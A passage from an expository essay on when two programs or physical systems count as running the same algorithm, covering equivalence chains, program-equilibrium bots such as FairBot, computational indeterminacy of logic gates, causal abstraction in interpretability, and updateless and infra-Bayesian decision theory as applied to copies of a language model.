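As Blass and colleagues acknowledge, this chain connects the two methods only for a fixed number of papers. A program that sorts lists of any length will still merge stacks when the list is long enough, whether it uses stacks of 1,000 or a million, so no increase in the stack size turns it into insertion sort for every list.

The program with 63 yes/no questions gives a chain without this gap, because the number of questions is fixed. The first version looks up the first answer in advance and finds the others as it needs them, the second looks up two in advance, and so on up to 63. Each version differs from the next by one advance lookup, although the first and the last work very differently.

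Small changes to a neural network's weights can form a similar chain. Rounding one weight out of billions usually makes almost no difference to a model, but rounding enough of them, one at a time, turns the shipped model into its quantized version. A longer series of small adjustments can turn it into any other model with the same architecture, including one that refuses every request.

### Equivalence for a purpose

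People may disagree about these cases because they want different things from an algorithm. Blass and colleagues describe two ways to combine a pair of programs when the second needs the first one's output. One way is to compute and store the whole output, which is fast but takes a lot of memory. The other is to recompute each character when the second program needs it, which saves memory but takes much longer. Someone with little memory would regard these as different algorithms, while someone with plenty of memory and time might see only two implementations of the same one.

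Gurevich and Huggins (1997), in *Equivalence Is In The Eye Of The Beholder*, make the same point about programs that match very closely. They list several reasonable meanings of equivalence:

- the same output for the same input
- the same output, with running times that grow at the same rate
- the same output in exactly the same time
- no difference that any observer could detect

Gurevich and Huggins compare two programs for a buffer with N slots that stores incoming items and sends them out in order. One program has two processes, one for input and one for output, and keeps count with whole numbers. The other has a process for each slot and keeps count with single bits. Gurevich and Huggins prove that every run of one program corresponds move by move to a run of the other. But the first program's counters keep growing and could eventually fill a small computer's memory, which can't happen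 with single bits. The second program's processes share 2N memory locations, compared with N + 2 in the first, so with 100 slots it would cost nearly twice as much on a system that charged for each shared location. Whether the programs are equivalent depends on whether the observer cares about these differences.

A purpose may not remove all the vagueness. Blass and colleagues suspect that even one person with one goal could accept every link in a chain and still deny that its ends are the same. But some purposes do draw a line. If a teacher has time for at most 400 comparisons, stacks of four papers are acceptable and stacks of eight are not. "Both fit within the limit, or neither does" is a perfectly good equivalence relation. It puts merge sort in a class with every other method that is fast enough, which is no definition of merge sort but is all the teacher needs. So the chains are a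 strong objection to an all-purpose relation and a weaker one to a relation made for a specific task. (Which relation a decision-maker should use is a further question.)

### Definitions of an algorithm

Other researchers have defined algorithms precisely despite these difficulties. Yanofsky treats an algorithm as a class of programs that are "essentially the same". He places algorithms between programs and functions, because several programs can express one algorithm and several algorithms can compute one function. Under his rules, a programmer can, for example, swap two unrelated tasks or write out the last pass of a loop separately without changing the algorithm. He applies the rules to a limited set of programs built from three operations and shows that the resulting algorithms have a richer mathematical structure than the programs. But he calls sameness "a subjective decision" and expects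 others to choose different rules.

Moschovakis, in *Elementary Recursive Algorithms*, identifies an algorithm with a system of equations over a stated list of basic operations. For merge sort, the main equation is

sort(u) = merge(sort(first half of u), sort(second half of u))

for any list u with more than one item, and a shorter list is its own sorted version. The equation doesn't specify which half a machine should sort first or where it should store the results. Moschovakis regards such choices as matters of implementation. He asks which of the many step-by-step programs for merge sort would *be* merge sort if algorithms were step-by-step procedures.

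To compare two programs, Moschovakis rewrites each one until no equation has one operation nested inside another. In the equation above, "first half of u" and each call to sort get their own named equations. He proves that the order of rewriting doesn't affect the result, apart from the names and order of the equations. Two programs express the same algorithm if their rewritten equations match one for one.

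This relation is transitive, and it counts no two neighboring methods in the exam-sorting chain as the same algorithm, because each stack size gives different equations. However, it also separates programs that most programmers would consider minor variants. The result also depends on the list of basic operations. The division version of Euclid's algorithm can use "remainder" directly if it is on the list, but if only subtraction is available, the programmer has to write out how to find a remainder, which changes the equations. Someone therefore has to choose a level of description before applying the definition.

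Dean (2016), in *Algorithms and the mathematical foundations of computer science*, argues that this problem affects the whole approach, because the way computer scientists talk about algorithms constrains the relation too loosely to single out one. Yanofsky could accept that, since he claims only to offer one workable definition among several. The objection matters more for a system trying to discover its own class, because each definition puts it in a different class.

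*When are two algorithms the same?* replaces the yes-or-no question with a distance, based on chains of changes that preserve what a program computes. Two neighbours in a chain could then be close while the ends are far apart, which would avoid the problem with transitivity. But the measure covers only programs that compute the same function, so it can't compare a quantized model with the original if they answer some questions differently.

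### Programs that read each other's source code

The choice of relation matters in practice when programs deal with their own copies. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. A player who defects against a cooperator gets more than 2, and the cooperator gets less than 1. A player therefore gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would get more if both cooperated. In one version of the game, the players submit programs that read each other's source code before choosing.

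*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) discusses a program it calls CliqueBot, which researchers had already described in the 1980s. CliqueBot cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two exact copies cooperate and get 2 each. But as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out for a program of this type, adding a comment to one copy makes the other defect. Renaming a variable has the same effect. In either case the texts differ, so both copies defect and get 1 each.

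A looser test would help only up to a point. If CliqueBot ignored variable names, it would still defect against a translation of itself into another programming language. It could recognise the translation by testing whether the two programs compute the same function, but no program can decide this for every pair of programs. CliqueBot could also simulate the other program, but if the other program simulates CliqueBot in turn, each simulation contains another and neither program finishes.

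Barasz and colleagues describe a different program, FairBot, which searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise, without checking whether the opponent is a copy. The proof has to be in Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers that can also express facts about programs.

Suppose two programmers write FairBot in different ways, as FairBot 1 and FairBot 2. Let A be the statement "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2" and B the statement "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1". Let □A mean "Peano Arithmetic proves A". The proof that the two programs cooperate, which Barasz and colleagues credit in its original form to Vladimir Slepnev, goes as follows.

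1. If there is a proof of A, FairBot 2 finds it and cooperates, so □A → B. For the same reason, □B → A. Peano Arithmetic can prove both statements from the programs' code.
2. Combining them gives (□A and □B) → (A and B).
3. A proof of "A and B" also provides a proof of each part, so □(A and B) → (□A and □B).
4. Steps 2 and 3 together give □(A and B) → (A and B). In words, if there is a proof that both programs cooperate, then both cooperate.
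5. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, holds that whenever Peano Arithmetic proves □S → S for some statement S, it also proves S. With "A and B" as S, Peano Arithmetic therefore proves that both programs cooperate.
6. Since the proof exists, each program finds it, and both cooperate.

Löb's theorem guarantees that a proof of mutual cooperation exists for two FairBots, so both cooperate rather than defecting for lack of a proof. This result depends on FairBot needing a proof in order to cooperate. By the same argument, two programs that cooperated unless they found a proof of defection would both defect.

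FairBot also never cooperates with a program that defects against it, provided that Peano Arithmetic proves only true statements. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses the same reasoning to show that a pair of FairBots is stable. If one player switched to a program that defects, the other player's FairBot would find no proof of cooperation and defect too, so the player who switched would get 1 instead of 2.

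None of the six steps depends on the programs having similar text. The two FairBots can be written in different programming languages, and under certain conditions they can even search for proofs in different formal systems. A FairBot that checks only proofs up to some length still cooperates with its copy if the limit is high enough.

Programs can cooperate in this way without being the same algorithm. FairBot cooperates even with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, so it gets a lower payoff than it would by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore construct PrudentBot, which also requires a proof, in a slightly stronger system, that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot but cooperates with FairBot and with other PrudentBots. Because FairBot and PrudentBot respond differently to CooperateBot, they count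 as different algorithms under all four candidate relations, even though they cooperate with each other.

The proofs are hard to find. Barasz and colleagues admit that their programs are often far from efficient. Against a language model, FairBot would need the weights as well as the source code, and sometimes the kernels and batch size too. If any of these were missing, FairBot could fail to find a proof and would then defect, even against a copy that was going to cooperate.

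## Whether the physical system settles which algorithm it runs

A rule for comparing programs helps a system find itself only if each machine in its world runs a definite program. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill argues that physical facts alone never determine which program a machine runs. His essay discusses the version of logical decision theory that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed.

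### Two calculators and a minus sign

MacAskill imagines an ordinary calculator and one from a foreign country that differs only in its minus signs, which appear in front of a result exactly when the ordinary calculator would show none. For 2 + 2, the ordinary calculator shows 4 and the foreign one shows −4. If people in that country use the minus sign as we do, their calculator adds the numbers and then reverses the sign of the result, so the two machines run different algorithms. But people there may instead write a minus sign in front of positive numbers and leave it off negative ones. In that case, both calculators just add, and only the notation differs.

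MacAskill's argument against functional decision theory has five steps.

1. The theory tells an agent to choose as if it were setting the output of its algorithm wherever that algorithm runs. It ignores correlations that have some other source.
2. An agent can therefore apply the theory only if there is a fact about which machines run its algorithm.
3. Which algorithm a machine runs depends on how someone interprets its inputs and outputs, as with the calculators.
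4. Nothing in the physics favours one interpretation over another, so the choice is arbitrary.
5. There is therefore no fact about which machines run the agent's algorithm, and the theory gives no definite advice.

He thinks the problem remains even if the theory requires only a *similar* algorithm. In his view, the best reply would be a convincing account of when two physical processes perform the same computation. But most existing accounts rely on mappings from physical states to computational ones, and many mappings are usually available, so these accounts imply that a great many processes run a great many algorithms. Some part of the American economy might match the agent's algorithm, and the agent would then have to choose as if it also controlled that part of the economy.

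The calculators support step 3 better than they support step 5. The foreign calculator shows −4 whenever the ordinary one shows 4, so each display determines the other, whatever the minus sign means. An agent whose answer appeared on the ordinary display could work out the foreign display without knowing anything about foreign notation. The dispute over notation therefore doesn't affect which outputs vary together. The economy is a harder case because a different mapping there links the agent to a different set of processes.

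In a reply to the essay, Abram Demski, a researcher in agent foundations, says he thinks he needs a fact about which algorithm a process runs anyway, to handle an agent's uncertainty about where in the world it is. The button example supports him, since even a causal agent has to know whether it could be in the quantized machine's room. Theories of consciousness on which suffering depends on the computation an organism performs require the same fact, so anyone who denies it must give up those theories. Demski's reply shows that denying the fact has serious consequences, but not that the fact exists, because a critic could accept those consequences and reject computational theories of the mind.

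Demski agrees that counting very many processes as running very many algorithms is one of the main obstacles to a satisfying account, and he concludes that a successful account should avoid this. He also compares the problem to that of a Bayesian, who already uses probabilities that no physical fact determines. How one output depends on another might be subjective in the same sense. He concedes that less indeterminacy is still better.

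### A gate that computes both AND and OR

Even logic gates may not offer a firm bottom level, although an engineer can measure what they do with a voltmeter. Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021), in *The indeterminacy of computation*, describe a gate with two inputs whose output is high (1.0 to 1.5 volts) if both inputs are high, and low (0.2 to 0.7 volts) otherwise. The last two columns of the table translate the voltages into 0s and 1s in two ways.

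| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If high means 1 | If low means 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low | high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| high | low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| high | high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

A logic gate whose output voltage is high only when both input voltages are high computes AND if high means 1. If low means 1 instead, the output is 1 when at least one input is 1, so the same gate computes OR. The electronic engineer Ralph Slutz gave essentially this example in about 1950.

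Fresco and colleagues treat the table of voltages as a scientific hypothesis about the gate, which measurements can refute. In their view, only the labels are open to choice, and for some functions that choice makes no difference. A NOT gate turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0 under either labelling, and a three-input gate that outputs the majority value also computes the same function under both. So does a circuit built entirely from such gates.

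Most circuits compute a different function if we swap 0 and 1 throughout. With the left-to-right kernel, the four-input unit described earlier computes "not d, and (a or b or c)", which is 1 for 7 of the 16 input combinations. After the swap, the same device computes "not d, or (a and b and c)", which is 1 for 9 of them.

One could avoid the choice by claiming only that the gate computes one of the two functions, AND or OR. Fresco and colleagues find this too uninformative for neuroscience, where it would end an investigation early. The claim may be enough for an agent that wants to know which outputs vary together, since swapping the labels doesn't change that. The philosopher Joe Dewhurst proposes defining the computation by the voltages themselves. Fresco and colleagues object that an AND gate working between 0 and 10 volts would then compute a different function from one working between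 50 and 100 volts. An agent that adopted Dewhurst's rule would have to deny that an exact copy of its files runs its algorithm if the copy is on a chip with a different operating voltage.

We have to decide which voltages to group together before we can label them. Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir illustrate this in *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy* with a device that has three voltage ranges: low (0–3 volts), middle (4–6) and high (7–10). Its output is high if exactly one input is high, low if both inputs are low, and middle otherwise. The function it computes depends on which ranges count as 1.

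| Ranges that count as 1 | Ranges that count as 0 | Function |
|---|---|---|
| high | low and middle | exclusive or (1 if the inputs differ) |
| low and middle | high | equivalence (1 if the inputs match) |
| middle and high | low | OR |
| low | middle and high | AND |

We can reinterpret numbers in a similar way. A device that adds also multiplies if we read each number x as 2^x, because 2 + 3 = 5 then becomes 4 × 8 = 32. Slide rules work on this principle. The user adds two lengths and reads off a product.

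Larger circuits restrict the choice of algorithm more than single gates do. For example, a chip that multiplies BF16 numbers cannot be interpreted as multiplying FP16 numbers, even though both formats use 16 bits. The bit pattern for 1.0 in BF16 represents 1.875 in FP16. The chip returns 1.0 for 1.0 × 1.0, so under the FP16 interpretation it returns 1.875 for 1.875 × 1.875, which is wrong. The chip could still be interpreted as computing some strange function of FP16 numbers other than multiplication.

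### Fixing the labels by what the device is connected to

The inside of a gate doesn't determine its labels, so several philosophers have looked for something outside it that does. *Author’s Reply to Oron Shagrir* retells Shagrir's example of a system S between two sensors and a mechanical arm. We would describe S as an OR gate in a set-up where the arm moves if either sensor is stimulated, and as an AND gate in one where the arm moves only if both are.

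The gate in the table above could serve in both roles without any change inside it, depending on the sensors and arm connected to it. If stimulating a sensor raises its voltage and a high output moves the arm, the arm moves only when both sensors are stimulated. If stimulation instead lowers the voltage and a low output moves the arm, stimulating either sensor is enough.

Shagrir concludes that what the states represent determines which function the system computes. In his view, the device with three voltage ranges implements every structure that fits it but typically computes only one function. Others have proposed different ways to single out a computation, according to the survey by Papayannopoulos and colleagues. Gualtiero Piccinini relies on how the system interacts with its immediate surroundings, without appealing to representation. Dewhurst and Dimitri Coelho Mollo choose the finest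 structure, which for this device keeps all three voltage ranges apart. Pragmatists leave the choice to the scientist's explanatory aims. In *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation*, Fresco, Artiga and Wolf appeal, where necessary, to the function the device serves in a wider system, even if the relevant effects are far from the device.

Connections do settle the labels in the two rooms with buttons. If a low voltage on the output wire starts the motor that presses the button, low means "press". But copies of an agent may not be connected to anything similar. If a predictor simulates the agent and writes the result to a log, the meaning of a low voltage depends on how the predictor reads the log. Using connections to settle the labels also makes a machine's algorithm depend on its surroundings. An electrician who rewired the arm could change which algorithm the gate runs,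 and an agent could gain or lose copies without any change inside any machine.

### Why one machine fits many descriptions at once

Hilary Putnam made a much stronger claim in 1988, that every ordinary physical object, such as a rock, implements every finite automaton (a machine with a fixed list of states and rules). Under Chalmers's definition of implementation, set out earlier, this claim is false, because the object must also be such that it would have followed the automaton's rules in situations that never arose, and for most automata a rock wouldn't have.

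However, the definition doesn't limit a machine to one algorithm. For example, a counter might cycle through 0, 1, 2 and 3, advancing one step with each press of a button. If we call the even states "off" and the odd states "on", every press switches between off and on, and nothing changes without a press. The counter therefore also implements the push-button lamp from the earlier example, including the rules that never came into play. If we instead call 0 and 1 "off" and 2 and 3 "on", the counter no longer matches the lamp, because only some presses switch between off and on. The physical facts rule out this grouping but are compatible with describing the machine as either a four-state counter or a lamp.

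Descriptions of a language model's server can be nested in the same way. One mapping goes from voltages to logic gate states, and another from groups of gate states to the rounded numbers in a kernel. Together, they map voltages to rounded numbers. If the transitions match at each stage, they also match overall, so the server implements both the gate and kernel descriptions. An agent can use Chalmers's definition to conclude that a rock is not running its algorithm, but not to decide whether to count a machine as running it if the machine shares a higher-level description with the agent and differs at a lower level.

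### Translating a trained network into an algorithm

In the examples so far, someone designed the machine with a computation in mind. Nobody chooses the algorithm that training builds into a network's weights. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks work, try to recover it afterwards. One of their main tools is *causal abstraction*. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if two procedures always give the same result: changing the network, running it and translating the outcome into the algorithm's terms, or translating the change and running the algorithm with it. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write this condition as

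τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

where L is the low-level system, H is the high-level algorithm, i is a change to L, ω(i) is the corresponding change to H, and τ translates the states of one into the states of the other.

One of their examples is a task that psychologists use to test abstract thought in children and animals. The input is two pairs of items, and the correct answer is "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. If each item is a 0 or a 1, then 1, 1, 0, 0 gets "yes" and 1, 0, 0, 0 gets "no". The obvious algorithm checks whether the first pair matches (B1) and whether the second pair matches (B2), then compares the two results.

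A small network, adapted here from theirs, does the task with arithmetic. From the inputs x1 to x4 it calculates four numbers and replaces any negative result with 0:

h1 = x1 − x2, h2 = x2 − x1, h3 = x3 − x4, h4 = x4 − x3

If the first pair matches, h1 and h2 are both 0, and otherwise one of them is 1. The network then adds up each pair of results, D1 = h1 + h2 and D2 = h3 + h4, and answers "yes" if

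|D1 − D2| − 0.99 × (D1 + D2)

is zero or less. To translate its states, we take B1 to be "match" if h1 equals h2, and B2 to be "match" if h3 equals h4.

We can now run the network on 1, 1, 0, 0 but overwrite h1 with 1, the value it would have if the first pair were 1, 0. D1 becomes 1 and D2 stays at 0, so the expression equals 0.01 and the network answers "no". In the algorithm, the corresponding change sets B1 to "no match" and leaves B2 at "match", so the answer is again "no". Researchers call this kind of swap an interchange intervention. They usually score how well an algorithm fits by the percentage of swaps for which the network's output agrees with the algorithm's.

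Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own set of units. In earlier work, Geiger and other colleagues could not find separate units for B1 and B2 in a network that had learned this kind of task. They found both variables after rotating the layer, which means describing its state with new coordinates that each mix many units. Geiger and colleagues therefore define implementation relative to a set of permitted translations. A system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the system after one of those translations.

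Whether a circuit implements an algorithm can depend on which translations are permitted, as another of their circuits illustrates. This circuit computes the final answer directly from all four inputs and separately records whether the first pair matches. No component records whether the second pair matches, but this can be inferred from the other two values, because the answer is "yes" only when both pairs match or neither does. Under a translation that includes this inference, the circuit implements the algorithm with two comparisons. To imitate a change to B1, a researcher then has to replace the rule by which the circuit computes its answer, because overwriting a stored value isn't enough.

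### Translations that fit every algorithm for a task

If every translation is permitted, networks lose much of their individuality. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network that performs the task, provided that five assumptions hold:

- the possible inputs can be put in a list, as texts can
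- no two inputs produce the same state in any layer
- in every layer, each possible output has some state that leads to it
- the network has room for the algorithm's variables, in a suitable order
- the network performs the task correctly

Roughly, the second assumption lets a sufficiently complicated translation recover the input from any layer and compute whatever variable the algorithm requires. The third guarantees that after a change to that variable, some state produces the required output. The translation can therefore perform computation that the network never performs. The second assumption could fail on a real chip, where rounding could give two inputs the same state. The theorem covers only changes that set variables to values other inputs could have produced.

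Under the result's assumptions, and with no limit on translations, two networks that compute the same function implement exactly the same algorithms for it. If an agent counts every machine running its algorithm as itself, it would therefore have to include every network with the same input-output function. No level of description between that function and the weights would tell these networks apart, so this standard could not distinguish merge sort from insertion sort.

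Sutter and colleagues also tested how easily researchers could find such translations. They trained small three-layer networks on a version of the matching-pairs task and tried to fit three algorithms to them. One algorithm compared both pairs, one compared only the left pair before computing the answer, and one copied the first item and did everything else in a single step. With linear translations, such as rotations, the fit of the two algorithms that compare pairs fell sharply in the third layer. With flexible non-linear translations, their fit was almost perfect in every layer. Even networks with random weights, which had learned nothing, scored above 80% on the algorithm that compares both pairs.

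The copying algorithm stayed near 50%, about chance, with every type of translation. Further experiments suggested that the translation was too small to extract the necessary information. Geiger and colleagues cite this difficulty as a sign that the required translations are contrived, and write that they "could not even be learned". That is true of the translations for the copying algorithm, but not of those for the other two algorithms.

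A second experiment used Pythia, a family of language models, with 31 million to 410 million weights. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. The algorithm finds the repeated name and outputs the other one. Only the larger models learned the task. But Sutter and colleagues fitted the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size and, less accurately, to the fully trained small models that fail at the task. These networks violate the theorem's fifth assumption, so in practice the problem also arises in cases the proof doesn't cover. For the largest model, a linear translation fitted better as training went on, roughly in step with the model's performance, whereas an eight-layer non-linear one fitted almost perfectly from the start.

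The flexible translations fit poorly when Sutter and colleagues tested them on names that had not appeared during fitting. A translation that works only for the names it was fitted on looks more like memorisation than a discovery about the model. Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction is uninformative without some assumption about how networks encode information, and they know of no principled way to balance a translation's accuracy against its complexity.

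Geiger and colleagues, by contrast, are willing to call even the contrived cases implementations, because the translation lets someone control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they think these cases lack explanatory value. If a child solves the matching task with shapes and faces by comparing each pair, we can predict that the child will also solve it with arrows that point up or down. A translation tailored to shapes and faces doesn't let us make that kind of prediction.

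Restricting the translations to linear ones helps only partly. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some linear translations also find false variables, by linking features of the network that have no causal connection. In one test, a more flexible linear translation found a pathway by which the gender of a sentence's subject controlled whether the verb was singular or plural. But rotations alone were too limited to recover meaningful variables on the harder tasks. Loosening the restriction to find more complicated variables therefore also risks finding false ones.

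### Counting the explanations of one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough for a computer to check an enormous number of explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed exclusive or. They list 56 formulas, with up to three levels, that build this function from simpler gates.

They first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still compute the exclusive-or function when everything else is removed, and found 85. They then looked for ways to interpret each unit in a circuit as a logic gate, and found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in all. They also searched in the opposite direction, starting from only two candidate algorithms and looking for units that carried the algorithm's variables and responded correctly to every interchange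 intervention. This gave 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

A single unit can have several interpretations for the same reason the device with three voltage ranges can. If a unit adds two inputs that are each 0 or 1, its value is 0, 1 or 2. Drawing the line between 0 and 1 makes it an OR gate, and drawing it between 1 and 2 makes it an AND gate. Later units rule out some of these readings but often leave several. Méloux and colleagues did not count swapping 0 and 1 as a new interpretation of a circuit, so the AND/OR problem doesn't explain the large number of interpretations.

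As the hidden layers widened from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that began with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match in the algorithm search, and none had exactly one interpretation of a circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, though the decline was no longer statistically significant beyond four gates.

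These counts overstate the disagreement somewhat, because even circuits that differ by a single connection count as different. The networks are also tiny, although Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s. They couldn't search the rest of that network. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) also points out that even perfect agreement under interventions doesn't necessarily reveal which part of a network carries a variable.

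Conversely, networks with the same behaviour can work differently inside. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examines 30 networks that read a string of 0s and 1s and track whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. All 30 are 100% accurate. The paper measures the smallest group of units that carries this information, meaning that replacing the units' values with those from another input changes the answer to match that input in more than 90% of cases. That group has two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. Training can change the size of a network's group while its accuracy stays the same. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reviews work on networks that add numbers around a circle, as on a clock face. In that work, small changes to the training settings led to qualitatively different algorithms, and some networks ran several imperfect versions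 of an algorithm in parallel.

Evidence from ordinary language models is more encouraging. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) examines groups of neurons that appear to produce an answer in models from three families, and tests every subset of each group. Alternative explanations are common when the model's confidence in its answer is low, and less common when it is high. Quantization and kernel changes also altered answers mostly when confidence was low. An agent may therefore be least able to determine how it reaches its answer, and whether a slightly different copy would reach the same one, when the decision is close.

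If several explanations fit everything a network has done so far, new inputs can sometimes show which is better. Geiger and colleagues cite work in which variables found with linear translations helped to predict how a model would behave on unfamiliar variants of a task. The explanation that predicts best may not be the most exact one. A network might follow the two-comparison algorithm except on one pair of items, which it wrongly treats as matching. Strictly, it implements a patched algorithm that includes the mistake, but Geiger and colleagues suggest that the simpler algorithm may still explain the network better and be more useful for predicting what it will do next. They also expect the appropriate limits on translation to differ between brains and artificial networks, and across tasks.

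## Theories that give the agent its source code

If the physical facts leave a machine running many algorithms at once, a decision theory can simply stipulate which one is the agent's. Updateless decision theory and infra-Bayesian physicalism both stipulate the source code. The agent has its own program from the start, and it looks for whatever in the world depends on that program's output. (Whether a program can really know its own code is a separate question.)

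In these theories, "source code" means a complete program that returns one output for each input. A language model's source code would have to include the weights and, where rounding can change an answer, the details of the arithmetic. Someone therefore still has to decide which of several slightly different programs to give the agent as its source code.

### Updateless decision theory

Wei Dai introduced updateless decision theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). The agent has its own source code S and a string X of all its memories and sensory data, and it must return a string Y. It models the world as a list of programs P1, P2 and so on, each of which could be the whole universe. It chooses Y in three steps.

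1. For each possible Y, it supposes that S returns Y on input X.
2. It estimates how likely each combination of histories ⟨E1, E2, …⟩ would then be, where E1 is everything that happens when P1 runs, E2 everything that happens when P2 runs, and so on.
3. It returns the Y with the highest expected utility, Σ P_Y(⟨E1, E2, …⟩) · U(⟨E1, E2, …⟩), where P_Y is the probability from step 2 and U measures how much the agent values the histories.

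The theory is called updateless because the agent never uses what it has seen to discard a world program. Dai illustrates this with a problem called counterfactual mugging. Omega, an imaginary being that is very good at predicting agents, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. The agent starts with $100. If Omega's predictions are perfect, an agent that pays ends up with $0 after heads and $10,100 after tails, an average of $5,050. An agent that refuses has $100 either way. The updateless agent therefore pays even after it has seen the coin land heads. Paying is still better on average when Omega's predictions are imperfect, as long as Omega is more than 1 percentage point more likely to predict payment from an agent that pays than from one that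 refuses.

The world programs don't have to contain S itself. Dai begins with programs that call S as a subroutine, then adds programs that call a different subroutine, S′, whose output is always the same as S's. He also allows looser relations, such as a subroutine that returns only the first bit of S's output, or one that matches S on some inputs but not others. A quantized version of S belongs in this last group.

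The two rooms with buttons could appear in a world program as two instructions:

- if S returns "press", add 1
- if Q returns "press", subtract 50

Here Q is the quantized version, and both programs receive the same input. If the second instruction called S itself, pressing would be worth −49 and the agent would refrain. Because the instruction calls Q, the agent has to estimate how much supposing that S presses raises the probability that Q presses. It refrains if the increase is more than 2 percentage points.

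Dai assigns this estimate to a "mathematical intuition subroutine" and says how it works is an open problem. The subroutine can't be a perfect test for equivalent programs, since no such test exists. The agent can identify its own program from its source code, but it relies mostly on the subroutine to determine which other programs matter.

Dai's proposal has a second open problem. He suggests viewing the universe as a program that runs S as a subroutine, but a program that computed the motion of every electron in the two rooms would contain no instruction that calls S. To use the theory, the agent would have to work out that the motion of certain electrons depends on what S returns.

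### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel define that dependence. In the interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy explains to Filan that the universe runs a program if the physical world would look different depending on the program's output.

Part of the motivation is a problem with agents that describe the world in terms of their own observations. Suppose a towel over an AI's camera turns every pixel black. An agent that prefers simple hypotheses would take seriously the hypothesis that the laws of physics change whenever every pixel is black, because it is short when stated in terms of camera data. Stated in terms of particles, it is extremely complicated, because a camera is an intricate object with no special role in physics. Kosoy and Appel therefore state hypotheses in physical terms, without bridge hypotheses, and the agent finds itself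 by searching the physical world for its source code.

The theory has four main components.

- Γ is the set of conceivable results of computations. Each element assigns an output to every program under consideration. With one program that returns 0 or 1, Γ has two elements, and with two such programs it has four.
- Φ is the set of physical states, each of which is a complete history of the universe. Different hypotheses can use different sets.
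- Θ is the agent's joint belief about Γ and Φ. It links the results of computations to what happens physically.
- Br(Θ), the *bridge transform* of Θ, adds a set α to each pair of a result and a physical state. The set α contains the results that the physical facts leave open. If every element of α gives a program the same output, the universe is running that program.

Θ is a set of probability distributions, and the agent judges each course of action by its worst expected loss across them. This lets the agent have what economists call *Knightian* uncertainty, which is uncertainty without definite probabilities. For technical reasons, Θ also contains weight assignments that sum to less than 1, and whenever it contains one assignment, it contains every smaller one.

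The formal definition determines which assignments of weights belong to Br(Θ). An assignment θ gives weights to triples (y, α, x), where y is an element of Γ, α is a subset of Γ and x is a physical state. It belongs to Br(Θ) if and only if

1. it gives weight only to triples in which y is in α, and
2. for every function s from Γ to Γ, pr(χ(s∗θ)) is in Θ.

In the second condition, s∗ replaces y with s(y) in every triple, χ deletes the triples in which s(y) is not in α, and pr drops α, leaving pairs of a result and a physical state. In other words, we may change the results of computations in any way that the physical facts leave open, and what we get must still fit the agent's belief Θ.

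### A universe with one program and one light

Suppose the universe contains only a light, which is red or green, and the agent is considering one program, which returns 0 or 1. The agent has no definite probability for the output, but it believes the light is green if the output is 0 and red if it is 1.

The triple (0, {0, 1}, green) represents an output of 0, a green light and a program that isn't running, since the physical facts leave both outputs open. When s replaces 0 with 1, the triple survives because 1 is in {0, 1}, and it becomes the pair (1, green). The agent believes that an output of 1 goes with a red light, so Θ gives this pair no weight, and the definition rules the triple out. The triple (0, {0}, green) passes the same test. Because 1 is not in {0}, the triple is deleted, leaving nothing that could conflict with Θ. The program is therefore certainly running.

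If the light is green whatever the output is, the pair (1, green) fits the agent's belief. The triple (0, {0, 1}, green) then passes, even though the program may not be running.

The light may also depend only partly on the output. Kosoy and Appel prove that the highest probability the agent can give to the program not running is 1 minus the total variation distance between the two distributions. With one light, this distance is the difference between the two probabilities of red.

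| How the light behaves | Chance of red if the output is 0 | Chance of red if the output is 1 | Highest probability that the program isn't running |
|---|---|---|---|
| It shows the output | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| It partly depends on the output | 30% | 80% | 50% |
| It ignores the output | 0% | 0% | 100% |

These are only upper limits. An agent can be certain that its algorithm is running somewhere, but never that it isn't. For example, even if the light ignores the output, the triple (0, {0}, green) also passes the test. Kosoy's explanation is that a more detailed description of the universe might always reveal further computations, perhaps in structures smaller than any physicists know of.

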